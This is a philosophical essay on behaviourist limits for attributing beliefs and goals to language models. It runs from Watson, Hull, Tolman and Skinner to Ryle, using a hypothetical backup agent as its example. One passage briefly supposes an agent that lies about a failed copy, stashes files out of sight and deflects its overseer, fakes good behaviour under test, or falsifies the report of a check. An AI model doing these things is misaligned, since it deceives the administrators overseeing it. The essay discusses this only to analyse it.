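# Behaviourist limits on attributing goals and beliefs to language models

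## What behaviourists limited, and why the question arises for language models

Behaviourism is a family of views in psychology and philosophy that tie the study of minds, or the meaning of talk about minds, to observable behaviour. It began in the United States in the 1910s as a protest against studying consciousness by asking people to report on their own experience, and it remained influential until cognitive science displaced it from about 1960 onwards. Moderate behaviourists accept that organisms have internal states, but they hold that attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to a system requires public evidence, which several observers can inspect, check and report to one another. This restriction is now relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, because people also describe these programs as believing and wanting things.

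The same behaviour can fit several accounts of what an agent believes and wants. Suppose a company uses a software agent that runs on a language model to clear an old server. The agent copies the files to another disk and sends the administrator the message "The backup is complete." It then makes a second copy of the same files before deleting the originals. The message suggests that the agent believes the backup is complete, while the second copy suggests that it has doubts. But a careful person who fully trusted the first copy might still make another out of habit. The agent's goal is also unclear. It might want to preserve the files, comply with a company rule about duplicates, or keep a copy for some use the administrator doesn't know about. Or it may believe and want nothing at all, and merely produce the sort of text and commands that human administrators produce.

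### Watson and the quarrel over introspection

Psychologists faced a similar gap between reports and facts a century ago. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded experimental psychology in Germany, had hoped for a science of experience modelled on chemistry, in which trained observers would look inward, break experience into its elements and find the laws by which they combine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Behaviorism*, the approach failed mainly because laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. The notorious example was imageless thought, or thinking without any mental picture or other sensory image, which observers reported in some laboratories but not in others.

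In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, the American psychologist John B. Watson (1913) concluded that the introspective method itself was at fault. He pointed out that physicists suspect the apparatus or materials when a replication fails, whereas introspective psychologists blamed the observer. Someone who could not find between three and nine grades of clearness in his attention was said to have poor introspection. So was someone who found a feeling reasonably clear, since feelings were supposed never to be clear. If every contrary report can be dismissed in this way, no evidence can count against the theory. Watson added that psychologists did not agree on what they were looking for. One would list the attributes of a visual sensation as quality, extension, duration and intensity, another would add clearness, and a third would add order. He expected them to be still arguing in two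 hundred years unless they gave the method up. *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity* dates the method's collapse to about 1925.

Watson's example of colour vision illustrates his replacement. An experimenter trains an animal to choose between two coloured lights by feeding it at one and punishing it at the other. The older psychologist would then ask whether the animal sees two colours, as people do, or two shades of grey. Watson asked whether the animal responds to the difference in wavelength or in brightness, which control experiments can answer. He wanted to test people in the same way, but he let them speak. He called asking a person whether two lights match an "abridged behavior method", a shortcut that avoids the training. The shortcut is useless when the experimenter suspects defective colour vision, because a subject with this defect will sincerely call the two lights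 identical. The experimenter must then use rewards and punishments to see whether the subject can learn to tell the lights apart.

On this view, words are behaviour. They are often convenient evidence, but other behaviour can correct them. In the server case, the message and the second copy are both behaviour, and Watson's method does not give the message priority just for being in English.

Watson claimed less than his reputation suggests. He admitted that psychologists could not study all of the more complex activities, such as imagination, judgement and reasoning, with the behavioural methods of his day. He also wrote "I confess I do not know" about whether a purely mental realm would be left over once psychologists had studied all behaviour.

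### Three claims under one name

The confession is worth taking seriously because the word "behaviourism" is used for three claims, and a person may hold any one of them without the others. The existence claim is that there are no inner mental states, which would mean the agent has no belief about the backup. The knowledge claim is that inner states may exist but nobody can know them in the way a science requires. If this is right, the agent may have a belief about the backup, but no observer could establish that it does. The need claim is that inner states, whether or not they exist, are not needed to explain behaviour. The agent's training and instructions would then account for the second copy, and adding a belief would explain nothing further.

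Few behaviourists have flatly denied that mental entities exist. Verhaegh, in *Mental States are like Diseases*, a study of the philosopher W. V. Quine, notes that those who reject mental entities usually argue that these are something other than what they seem. Watson, for example, proposed that thought processes are really motor habits in the larynx. He was explaining what thinking is, so he was not denying that people think.

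Methodological behaviourists rely on the knowledge claim and hold that science should use only publicly observable data. In *About Behaviorism* (1974), B. F. Skinner wrote that most of them accepted that mental events exist but excluded them from consideration. His own radical behaviourism relies instead on the need claim, since he located the causes of behaviour in an organism's history and environment. He accepted private events, such as a felt toothache, as real events in the body and as behaviour in their own right, but denied that they belong to a non-physical mind.

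Logical behaviourism is the thesis that statements about minds mean the same as statements about behaviour or dispositions to behave, where a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. (Gilbert Ryle's analysis of belief is the best-known relative of this view.) Carl Hempel gave the standard illustration in 1935, which Verhaegh quotes. "Paul has a toothache" means that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, that he answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is the matter, that an examination reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp, and so on for all the tests that would verify the statement. Hempel made none of the three claims. He regarded the question of whether mental states really exist as a pseudo-problem, and on his account there is no special obstacle to knowing them, because there is nothing to know beyond what the tests show. By 1947 he had retreated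 to the view that every psychological hypothesis must have observable test conditions, but that these need not exhaust its meaning.

Moderate behaviourism is close to that later position. Moderate behaviourists reject the existence claim but accept a weakened knowledge claim. They hold that observers can learn about internal states only by inference, and that an attribution may go no further than the public evidence supports. The psychologist William Uttal was more pessimistic about how much such inference can reveal. Moderate behaviourists have no general doctrine on the need claim, and they allow an internal state into an explanation if it contributes to it.

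The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Behaviorism* distinguishes behaviourism as a doctrine from behaviourism as an attitude, which is to demand behavioural evidence for any psychological hypothesis. For example, if a man would act the same whether he believed that it was raining or that it was not, nobody has grounds for attributing one belief to him rather than the other. This demand can look like common sense, and the entry says there is nothing truly exciting about it. I think a moderate behaviourist could fairly say that the view becomes interesting again when we ask how much evidence an attribution needs and what kinds of evidence qualify.

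Quine, who called his own position "moderate behaviorism", had an answer to the first of these questions. In lectures of 1980, as Verhaegh reports, he compared mental states to diseases. A doctor can diagnose a disease from its signs, and often from what the patient tells her, before anyone knows which germ causes it. Behaviour is likewise evidence that there is something to explain, and the explanation ultimately lies in the nervous system. Quine accepted mental terms that went somewhat beyond observation if they simplified the theory as a whole, much as physicists posit electrons, but he warned against terms "habitually beyond the control of behavioral criteria". He also allowed that a diagnosis may have no underlying disease. Doctors once diagnosed "the vapours", but the symptoms had no single cause. Similarly, "the agent believes that the backup is complete" may refer to one definite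 condition inside the machine, or, like "the vapours", to no single condition.

### Belief, goal and what makes an attribution true

A belief is an attitude to a content, which is whatever follows the word "that". If the agent believes that the backup is complete, it takes that content as true. A goal is a different attitude to a content. If the agent has the goal that the files survive, it is disposed to make that happen. A belief and a goal can have the same content. The agent might believe that the backup is complete, have the goal that it be complete, or both at different moments.

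Actions reveal beliefs and goals only in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Roderick Chisholm and illustrates it with a dental appointment. Arriving at two o'clock is a sign that someone believes the appointment is at two only if they want to be on time. Similarly, the second copy is a sign that the agent doubts the first only if its goal is to keep the files safe. If its goal is to follow a rule about duplicates, the second copy doesn't show what it believes about the first.

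Philosophers also disagree about what would make such an attribution true. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour when it is treated as rational, so the agent believes that the backup is complete if that belief, together with suitable goals, predicts its behaviour better than rival attributions do. Representationalists hold that a belief or desire is an inner state that has a particular content and plays the right causal role. For them, successful prediction is only evidence, and the attribution is false if no state inside the agent carries that content and guides what it does next.

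### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed while people use the model. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of earlier commands and the model's own output so far. To produce the next token, a computer combines this text with the weights in a long series of calculations. The intermediate results are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the text. The final result is a probability for every possible next token. After "The backup is", for example, "complete" might have a probability of 90 per cent and "running" 4 per cent. The computer then samples, which means it draws one token at random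 according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as a command to delete a file.

An instance is a model together with one particular text in its context window. In the server case, thousands of instances may be running on the same weights, but only one has this server's records in its context. If anything there believes that this backup is complete, that instance is the natural candidate. A tendency to make second copies, however, may come from the weights and appear in every instance that has files to delete.

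An engineer can restore the agent's context to the moment after the message and sample a thousand runs from there, whereas Watson, like any experimenter, could not return a rat to exactly the condition it was in before a trial. If the second copy appears in 940 runs, it reflects a stable tendency, but if it appears in 12, the administrator saw an unusual sample. Engineers with access to the model can also record the activations in each run, so its inner workings are fully open to inspection, unlike the germ that Quine's doctor could not see. But even a complete record of the activations does not show which of them, if any, amount to a belief.

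### Why the attributions matter

If the first copy had failed halfway, the message to the administrator would have been false. Its words and the damage would be the same whether the agent was mistaken or lying. The agent was mistaken if it believed the message, but it lied if it believed that the copy had failed and meant the administrator to think otherwise, since lying is asserting what one believes to be false with the intention that someone accept it.

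Deception is broader than lying, because an agent can deceive with a true statement. An agent that had put the second copy somewhere it should not be might truthfully report that the backup was complete, to stop the administrator from looking further. In discussions of AI safety, "scheming" usually means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding this from them, for instance by behaving well when it expects a test. That description attributes to the system both a goal and beliefs about its overseers.

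Defining deception by its effects, as regularly producing false beliefs in users, would avoid these attributions but is too broad, because it would include a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. The difference between error and deceit matters in practice. If the problem is a mistake, an administrator can add a check that compares the copy with the original. The same check may not help much against an agent that conceals failures on purpose, if the agent can also write the report of the check's result.

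## Hull, Tolman and Skinner on states inside the organism

An observer who calls the agent mistaken rather than deceitful makes a claim about its inner state as well as its message. By about 1930 many American psychologists had decided they could not avoid such claims, even about rats. Two rats at the same turning in the same maze may behave differently because only one is hungry or only one has been there before. Edward Tolman at Berkeley and Clark Hull at Yale therefore added terms for the animal's condition between stimulus and response, and tried to link each to something an experimenter could measure. B. F. Skinner agreed that there are events inside the animal but thought these terms unnecessary.

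### Tolman's mazes

Tolman's best-known evidence is an experiment he published with C. H. Honzik in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, a second never found any, and a third found none for ten days and then found food from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, the third group performed as well on day 12 as the group that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008) adds that the third group went on to do even better, and that rats had improved somewhat even while getting no food.

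The result is hard to reconcile with the view that animals learn through reward. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated that view in his law of effect, which holds that a response followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur. If this were all there is to learning, the late-fed rats should have started almost from scratch on day 11 and improved gradually, as the daily-fed rats had, because one meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food, when they looked like slow learners, but had not used this knowledge until there was a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

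In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman argued that a rat's nervous system selects among incoming impulses and works them into a tentative map of routes and surroundings, which determines what the animal does. He compared the brain to a map control room. His rivals, he wrote, treated it like an old telephone exchange, in which each incoming call goes straight through to an outgoing line. A narrow map contains only one path to the food, so a rat needs a wider map to find a way round if that path is blocked.

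Latent learning alone does not establish that rats have such maps. A rat could learn which turning at each junction leads onwards and which is a dead end without knowing how the junctions are arranged. A 1946 experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish seemed to provide better evidence. Rats were trained to cross a circular arena and reach a food box by an indirect route with several turns. The experimenters then replaced the route with paths radiating from the arena, and some of the rats chose the one that led straight to where the food had been. These rats seem to have worked out the direction from a stored layout, but the philosopher Delmore (2025) points out in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that a visible light was aimed at the food's location during both training and testing. A rat that had only learned to head for the light would have chosen the same path. The 1930 experiment is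 good evidence that rats can learn something before their performance shows it, but the case for a map is weaker than many later accounts suggest.

### Hull's multiplication

Hull wanted a theory from which he could calculate behaviour. Earlier behaviourists had explained a response by the stimulus alone, in the pattern S → R. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hull's revised pattern as S & O → R, where O stands for the state of the organism. The two O-variables that matter most here are habit strength, which measures how firmly training has connected a response with a stimulus, and drive, which measures how strongly a need such as hunger is currently motivating the animal.

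In 1949 Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, set out eighteen postulates, which he had developed in notebooks going back to 1915. One of them gives the reaction potential, or the strength of an animal's tendency to make a response, as the product of five quantities. Besides habit strength and drive, these are the intensity of the signal, the amount of food used as a reward, and the delay before the reward arrives. If the last three all have the value 1, the rule becomes:

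reaction potential = habit strength × drive

Habit strength runs from 0 to 1 and rises with each rewarded trial, but each trial adds less than the one before. Suppose ten rewarded trials raise a rat's habit strength to 0.5, and ten more raise it by half the remaining distance, to 0.75. If the rat is very hungry, with a drive of 8 on an arbitrary scale, its reaction potential is 0.75 × 8 = 6. After a meal its drive may be only 2, which gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Hull also assumed a threshold that the reaction potential must exceed before the animal responds. If the threshold is 2, the rat runs when it is very hungry but not after the meal, although its habit strength is the same in both cases.

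With drive at zero, the reaction potential is 0.75 × 0 = 0, and the rat does not run, however well it knows the maze. Its habit strength is still 0.75, so it will run again once it is hungry. A very hungry rat with no training also has a reaction potential of zero, since 0 × 8 = 0. Hull multiplied the two quantities because adding them would give the untrained rat a reaction potential of 8 for a response it had never learned. A full stomach does not guarantee zero drive, because Hull held that some needs partly activate habits learned under others. A thirsty rat might still run to the food box just after eating.

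The rule also shows why one observation cannot separate what an animal has learned from what it needs. A reaction potential of 1.5 might belong to the well-trained rat after its meal, or to a hungry rat with a drive of 8 and a habit strength of less than 0.2. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by withholding food from the well-trained rat until its drive is also 8, because its reaction potential will then rise to 6. Chisholm's point about beliefs and goals has the same form, so an observer trying to separate the agent's belief about the first copy from its goal must vary one while keeping the other fixed.

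Hull's rule can also accommodate latent learning. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull made habit strength depend partly on the amount of food, so a rat that received no reward could form no habit. By 1949 he had made the amount of food a separate factor, incentive, which multiplies habit strength. A follower of Hull could then say that the late-fed rats had been forming a habit all along but ran badly because the incentive was low. Food on day 11 raised the incentive, and their performance improved sharply. But Hull still held that a habit grows only when a need diminishes, so on his account the rats must have received some small reward in the empty maze, perhaps relief at being lifted out. The slight improvement of the unfed rats fits this explanation and Tolman's view that they learned without any reward equally well.

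### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

A habit strength of 0.75 might be a real condition of the rat's nervous system or just a convenient number. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued that their fellow psychologists were using both kinds of term without distinguishing them. They proposed calling a term an intervening variable if it only summarises relations between things that experimenters observe, and a hypothetical construct if it refers to an entity or process claimed to exist beyond those observations.

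MacCorquodale and Meehl illustrated the distinction with examples from electricity. Saying that a wire has a certain resistance means that a given voltage will produce a given current. An electron, however, is supposed to be a thing, so statements about electrons mean something more than the observations that support them. They followed the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in calling this extra content "surplus meaning".

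Three tests separate the two kinds of term. An intervening variable involves only words that experimenters can define through their measurements. They can calculate its value by grouping terms in the equations that fit the data. If those equations hold, the statements about the variable are correct, because they claim nothing else. A hypothetical construct fails all three tests. For example, physicists can assume that a gas consists of tiny moving particles and derive the law that its pressure multiplied by its volume is constant at a given temperature. But they cannot derive the existence of the particles from the law, because the law could be true of a gas made of something else.

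On these tests, habit strength in Hull's equations is an intervening variable. In 1943 he calculated it from four measurable quantities, including the number of rewards and their delay. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that grouping the terms of his equation differently gives fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables. Someone who accepts the equation therefore cannot deny that habit strength exists, only object that it is an inconvenient way to divide up the formula. Tolman's "demand", which sums up how an animal's feeding schedule and similar conditions affect its behaviour, is also an intervening variable. So is drive, as long as it stands only for the effect of things like hours without food.

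Some of Hull's other terms are hypothetical constructs. He supposed that a rat on its way through a maze already makes small parts of the response it will make at the goal, such as slight chewing movements, and that the sensations from these movements affect what it does next. He called this the fractional anticipatory goal response. Hull could have been wrong that it occurs even if all his predictions had come true. His "afferent neural interaction" is another hypothetical construct, a supposed process in which sensory impulses that arrive together alter one another. Inhibition is a mixed case. In the equations it is an amount by which the tendency to respond is reduced, but in the accompanying text Hull wrote of an inhibitory substance that the bloodstream removes.

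MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted hypothetical constructs, without which physics would lose much of its theory, but they objected when writers introduced a term as a summary label and later used it for an inner process without saying so. Their example was Freud's libido. A writer may introduce it as a general name for sexual needs, but a few pages later it flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels, although nobody thinks the brain has pipes for it to flow through. They held that any claim that an inner process exists should fit the findings of neighbouring sciences. The same shift can happen when someone fits a number to a language model's outputs, labels it "belief", and later treats it as a thing inside the model that produces those outputs.

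Tolman's map is hard to classify because he changed his account of what his terms meant. In the 1930s he said that experimental operations wholly defined his intervening variables. By 1949 he had read MacCorquodale and Meehl and announced that he would replace pure intervening variables with hypothetical constructs, because a summary of past results does not suggest new ones. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, takes this as an admission that Tolman had been thinking of real states inside the rat all along. Delmore disagrees. He reads the map as a device, sometimes literally a diagram, that psychologists used to set out the causes of an animal's behaviour. He cites a 1959 text in which Tolman calls his inner terms "merely an aid to thinking".

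The statements of 1949 and 1959 are compatible, since a psychologist may want a model rich enough to suggest new experiments without claiming that the animal contains anything like it. But in 1948 Tolman had written that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that Tolman already used "field map" as a name for a kind of diagram, which may explain the term but not why Tolman placed the map in the brain.

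### Skinner's case against inner causes

Skinner, whose radical behaviourism traces behaviour to history and environment, said his disagreement with this approach began with a choice of word. In a 1989 passage that Moore quotes, he recalled that he had spoken of "third variables" where Tolman spoke of "intervening" ones. Both wanted to explain why the same stimulus does not always produce the same response. But for Skinner these variables were conditions such as hours without food, which an experimenter can set from outside. Once psychologists called the variables "intervening", they began to look for them inside the animal.

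Skinner's argument starts from his view that private events are real and are themselves behaviour. Adding two numbers silently is much the same as adding them aloud, except that nobody else can observe it.

If inner events are behaviour, they need an explanation too. Saying that a man drank because he was thirsty doesn't explain why he was thirsty, and Skinner would look for the answer in the man's history, such as a day without water. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described a three-link chain in which lack of water leads to thirst and thirst leads to drinking. If both steps are reliable, so is the link from lack of water to drinking, and an experimenter can predict or cause the drinking without mentioning thirst. The inner event therefore adds nothing to prediction and control, which for Skinner were the aims of the science. He wrote that the trouble with inner processes "is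 not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An engineer who explains a language model's apparent goals by what its training rewarded reasons the same way.

The argument depends on knowing the organism's history. A doctor who measures the salt in a patient's blood can predict that the patient will drink without knowing how long he has gone without water. Skinner agreed that independent information about the middle link, the inner state, would make the first link, the deprivation, unnecessary for prediction, but he thought that psychologists rarely had any. They usually inferred the thirst from the drinking and then used it to explain the drinking, which is circular. His concession means that whether inner states are irrelevant depends on what an observer can find out.

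Skinner also explained how people learn to talk about private events. Parents cannot feel a child's toothache, so they teach the word from what they can see, such as a swollen cheek or a hand held to the jaw. Later the child says "toothache" when only the pain is present. Because the parents could not check the pain itself, the word never becomes as exact as "red" or "square". Moore adds that much apparently mental talk is not prompted by private events. It may concern physiology, a disposition, or a relation between behaviour and circumstances, as when "attention" means that someone's behaviour depends on a certain feature of the situation. Or it may be what Skinner called an explanatory fiction, an invented cause that people accept because everyday language is full of such causes. A radical behaviourist would probably take the sentence "the agent believes that the backup is complete" as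 a remark about a disposition, and would call it a fiction if anyone offered it as the cause of the agent's message.

Hull and Skinner are often grouped together as strict behaviourists, and both took mental events to be physical. For this reason, the historian Mills (1998) writes in *Control* that Hull, too, can count as a radical behaviourist if one considers his unpublished papers. But the two men disagreed about method. Hull took Newton's mechanics as his model and tried to deduce behaviour from postulates, revising them when a deduction failed. Skinner thought that order would appear in the behaviour itself if the experimenter controlled the right conditions, and that elaborate theories got in the way. In 1938 Skinner said that his approach was closer to Tolman's than to Hull's.

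Hull and Skinner differed less in their equations than in their stated principles. MacCorquodale and Meehl observed that by 1943 Hull was testing most of his postulates directly, by varying one condition at a time, much as Skinner might have done. They also noted that Skinner's early work had an intervening variable, the "reflex reserve", or the total number of responses an animal will still make without further training. The lasting difference concerned the nervous system. Hull claimed that sensory impulses alter one another, and he would have had to withdraw that claim if physiologists had found that they never do. Skinner made no claims about what happens inside the organism, so a discovery about the brain could count neither against his position nor in its favour.

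### Chomsky's review and MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner's argument works only if a psychologist can describe an organism's history and surroundings without implicitly referring to its mental states. This is easy with a rat in a box. The stimulus is a light that the experimenter switches on, and the reinforcement is a food pellet that makes the rat press the lever more often. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner applied the same terms to human speech, and two years later the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a review of the book that they lose their meaning when used this way.

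Chomsky gave the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control this response. But the person might instead have said that the picture was hanging too low or that it clashed with the wallpaper, and for each remark one could name a different property as the stimulus. We can identify the stimulus only after we hear the response, by working out what the speaker had in mind. Chomsky argued that the stimulus is therefore no longer part of the outside world in any useful sense. He made a similar complaint about "reinforcement". Skinner allowed that a writer could be reinforced by the thought of readers who had not yet been born. If something can reinforce a person without ever reaching them, saying that it reinforces them means only that they want it or hope for it. Chomsky concluded that Skinner had translated everyday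 mental talk into laboratory vocabulary without explaining anything. He held that children can learn a language only because they have innate mechanisms for it.

Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had helped to sort Hull's terms, published the chief reply to Chomsky in 1970. He argued that Chomsky had misjudged what kind of book he was reviewing. Skinner had offered the hypothesis that the laws found in animal laboratories also cover speech, and a hypothesis can have content before anyone tests it. MacCorquodale thought it was an empirical question which property of the painting controls the remark. Many properties may be able to control some remark, and circumstances such as who is listening and what they have just asked help determine which one does on a given occasion. An experimenter could vary these and see whether the person still says "Dutch". Meehl had already suggested in 1950 how to keep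 "reinforcement" from being circular. If an event strengthens one response, we can predict that it will strengthen others, and the prediction may turn out false.

This reply restores a meaning to Skinner's terms, but it doesn't supply the explanations he had promised. Nobody has a complete record of what a speaker has heard and said, or can return the speaker to the moment before the remark and change the painting. Language models don't present the second obstacle, since an engineer can change one word of a prompt and run the model again. But part of Chomsky's objection still applies. Suppose an agent makes a second copy whenever its prompt implies that the first one failed. Countless prompts could imply this, and they may have no words in common. An observer can identify the stimulus in every case only by understanding what the prompts mean.

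### States as classes of histories

The psychologist John Staddon trained in Skinner's tradition and came to think that it had left out something necessary. In the 1999 preface to his book *Behaviorism*, he praises Skinner's experimental methods but calls radical behaviourism an unsatisfactory philosophical basis for psychology. He answers "No" to the old question of whether psychologists can get by with just stimuli and responses.

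He proposes defining an internal state as a class of histories after which the organism would respond in the same way to anything that happened next. For example, if a ticket costs 20 pence, a machine that has received two 5-pence coins is in the same state as one that has received a single 10-pence coin. Both will issue a ticket for another 10 pence, and both will respond identically to any later sequence of coins. Someone who knows the machine's state can therefore predict its response to later coins without knowing which coins it has already received.

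Two animals that behave alike at one moment can still be in different states. Suppose one rat has explored Tolman's maze for ten days without food and another has never seen it. Even if they made the same number of errors on their next run, their states would differ, because food in the goal box would soon make the first rat much faster than the second. Staddon's definition also improves on Skinner's chain here. Skinner could predict the difference from the two histories, but he had no short way to express what many different histories have in common. A state in Staddon's sense expresses this while remaining tied to what observers can see.

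The definition applies directly to a language model with fixed weights, for which the history is the text in its context window. Suppose one prompt reads "The copy finished at noon and the files match" and another reads "The files match and the copy finished at noon", and the model gives every possible continuation exactly the same probability after both. The two prompts then put the model in the same state. The states remain the same if a user later adds the same message to both prompts. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and a model normally gives every token a probability above zero. Since the message is equally probable after both prompts, and so is the message followed by any further text, that further text must also be equally probable once the message has been added.

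Real prompts will rarely meet this condition. If the user asks which fact came first, a competent model will answer differently after each of the two prompts, so the prompts produce different states. An engineer can usefully require only that the prompts lead to the same behaviour over a chosen range of follow-ups, such as commands to check or delete files. Even then, a thousand samples after each prompt cannot prove that the behaviour is the same, because a rare follow-up might still reveal a difference.

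Staddon's states have little surplus meaning. Two prompts that put the model in the same state may produce different activations, just as the two ticket machines may hold different coins. The definition also doesn't give a state any content. An engineer may find that a large class of prompts leads the agent to skip the second copy and delete the originals, but calling that state a belief that the backup is complete requires a further argument.

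## Ryle's analysis of belief as a set of dispositions

Staddon's definition doesn't settle when a state counts as a belief with a particular content. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had proposed an answer fifty years earlier in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak, reason and feel in the many ways that would be appropriate if it were true. On this view, an observer who has established the dispositions has established the belief, because the belief consists entirely of those dispositions.

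### The category mistake

Ryle was attacking a view of the mind that he traced to Descartes and called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". On this view, each person has a body, which occupies space and which anyone can observe, and a non-spatial mind that only its owner can observe. Saying that a woman believes the shop is shut would then report something only she can observe.

Ryle's main objection to treating beliefs as hidden inner states was that nobody could then know what anyone else thinks. Someone who has looked inside many railway signal boxes can infer from a moving signal that a person has pulled a lever. But nobody has looked inside another person's mind, and one's own mind is only a single case to generalise from. Yet teachers, magistrates and friends constantly judge what people think, and correct their judgements when these turn out to be wrong. Ryle concluded that the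 judgements must be about something people can check.

Ryle thought that people who look for a belief in addition to everything the believer does, says and feels are making a category mistake, which means treating a term as if it belonged to one logical type when it belongs to another. A visitor to Oxford makes this mistake if he sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. He has already seen it, because the University is just the way these places work together. Someone new to cricket makes the same mistake if he watches the bowlers, batsmen and fielders and asks which player supplies the team spirit.

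These examples show that such mistakes happen. They don't show that "belief" works like "university" rather than like "boiler", which names a further thing that a visitor might not have seen. Ryle therefore needed a positive account of belief, and he based it on dispositions. Glass is brittle even if it never breaks, because it would break if struck. Brittleness shows itself in nearly the same way every time, but many dispositions show themselves in different ways. A hard object, for example, resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it and makes a ball bounce. Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in many different situations to describe her pride, because naming one thing she tended to do would not have been enough.

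Ryle considered belief a disposition of this varied kind. He thought philosophers had wrongly looked for one characteristic act of believing, such as silently asserting "the earth is round" with a feeling of confidence. People rarely do this, and even if a man did it all day, we wouldn't say he believed the earth was round unless he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other things that fit this belief.

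A single performance is weak evidence of a disposition. A soldier may hit the bull's eye by luck or by skill, and a film of the shot would not show which. Ryle would look at the soldier's next few shots, at whether he adjusts when the wind strengthens, and at the advice he gives his neighbour. Engineers collect the same sort of evidence when they restore an agent's context and sample it repeatedly under altered conditions.

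### Thin ice and the second copy

Ryle's fullest list of what a belief involves describes a man who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The man skates warily and warns other skaters. He tells himself and others without hesitation that the ice is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to shudder and to imagine disasters. The table gives examples of some of these dispositions, alongside what one would expect of a software agent that believed its backup was complete.

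| Occasion | Skater who believes that the ice is thin | Agent that believes that the backup is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about it | Says that the ice is thin | Reports that the backup is complete |
| Someone denies it | Objects | Points to the record of the finished copy |
| Something follows from it | Concludes that children should stay away from the middle | Concludes that deleting the originals will lose nothing |
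| It is time to act | Keeps to the edge | Deletes the originals without copying them again |
| There is nothing to do but wait | Imagines accidents and shudders | No clear counterpart |

The agent's message to the administrator matches the first row of the table, but the agent's second copy conflicts with the fourth. The administrator does not yet know how the agent reacts when someone denies that the backup is complete, or what it concludes about whether the files are safe, but could find out by asking.

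Ryle described a skater in much the same position, who keeps declaring that the ice will hold but stays at the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts. Ryle says the skater's behaviour shows he has qualms, however often and firmly he denies it. By the same reasoning, the agent has doubts about its first copy. But the evidence of doubt is stronger for the skater, because several of his actions point the same way and we can safely assume that he wants to keep his children from drowning. The agent has performed only one action that suggests doubt, and we don't know its goal.

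### What Ryle did not deny

Ryle accepted that people think silently. A boy who does a sum in his head is calculating just as much as one who does it on paper. Ryle compared silent thinkers to a deaf person who makes signs behind his back to keep his thoughts to himself, and who is still thinking even if someone sees the signs. But silent speech does not guarantee thought, since a person can babble inwardly as well as aloud. Inner words are therefore further evidence to weigh alongside actions, and on this view the same holds for notes that an agent writes to itself before it issues a command.

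According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle is usually read as replacing Descartes's dualism with philosophical behaviourism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as a behaviourist because he emphasised outward behaviour and explained thought through dispositions. Ryle expected the label and called it harmless. He credited behaviourist psychologists with helping philosophers to suspect that the picture of two worlds was a myth.

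The behaviourist label fits Ryle only in part, however. He rejected the view, which he associated with Thomas Hobbes, that thinking is just making complicated noises and movements. A clown who trips on purpose may move exactly like a clumsy man who trips by accident, but only the clown's tumble displays skill. A skill is a disposition, so for Ryle the difference lies in what the clown can and would do on other occasions. In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Devin Sanchez Curry (2018) calls it a mistake to classify Ryle as a logical behaviourist, because Ryle included feeling, inferring and imagining among the things that believers are disposed to do. Ryle's thin-ice list supports Curry, since it includes imagining an accident, which nobody else can observe.

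Ryle had no programme for a science of behaviour. If a farmer brings his pigs home unsold because prices were lower than he expected, Ryle thought that everyone already knows the cause and no psychologist will discover a truer one. He thought psychologists were needed mainly to explain failures of people's abilities, such as why a straight line looks bent when it crosses certain patterns. Like Skinner, he thought ordinary actions can be explained without hidden inner causes. But Skinner wanted to replace everyday explanations that cite beliefs and motives, whereas Ryle thought most of them were sound.

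### Reasons and causes

To defend everyday explanations, Ryle had to say how a belief or motive can explain an action without being a hidden event that causes it. He distinguished two senses of "because". "The glass broke because a stone hit it" names the event that caused the breaking. "The glass broke because it was brittle" means that the glass would break whenever something struck it sharply, and that this is what happened, without naming the event that caused it.

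Ryle argued that explaining an action by its motive means citing a disposition. To say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that he generally takes his chances to win admiration and envy, and that the boast was one of these occasions. He need not have felt a pang of vanity just before he spoke. Even if he had, the pang would be only one of a thousand things happening at that moment, any of which might have caused the boast. Suppose a man gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, either from patriotism or to escape military service. To decide which, Ryle would look at whether the man's other words and actions suit a patriot or someone who fears physical danger.

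In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson objected that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, but not do it for that reason. Suppose the agent doubts its first copy and also has instructions to make duplicates. Either would make sense of the second copy, but perhaps the agent made it for only one of these reasons. Davidson held that the reason someone acts on must cause the action. He agreed with Ryle that we explain an action by fitting it into a larger pattern, but thought this left open what kind of explanation it is. According to Curry, the consensus among philosophers has been firmly against Ryle since that paper.

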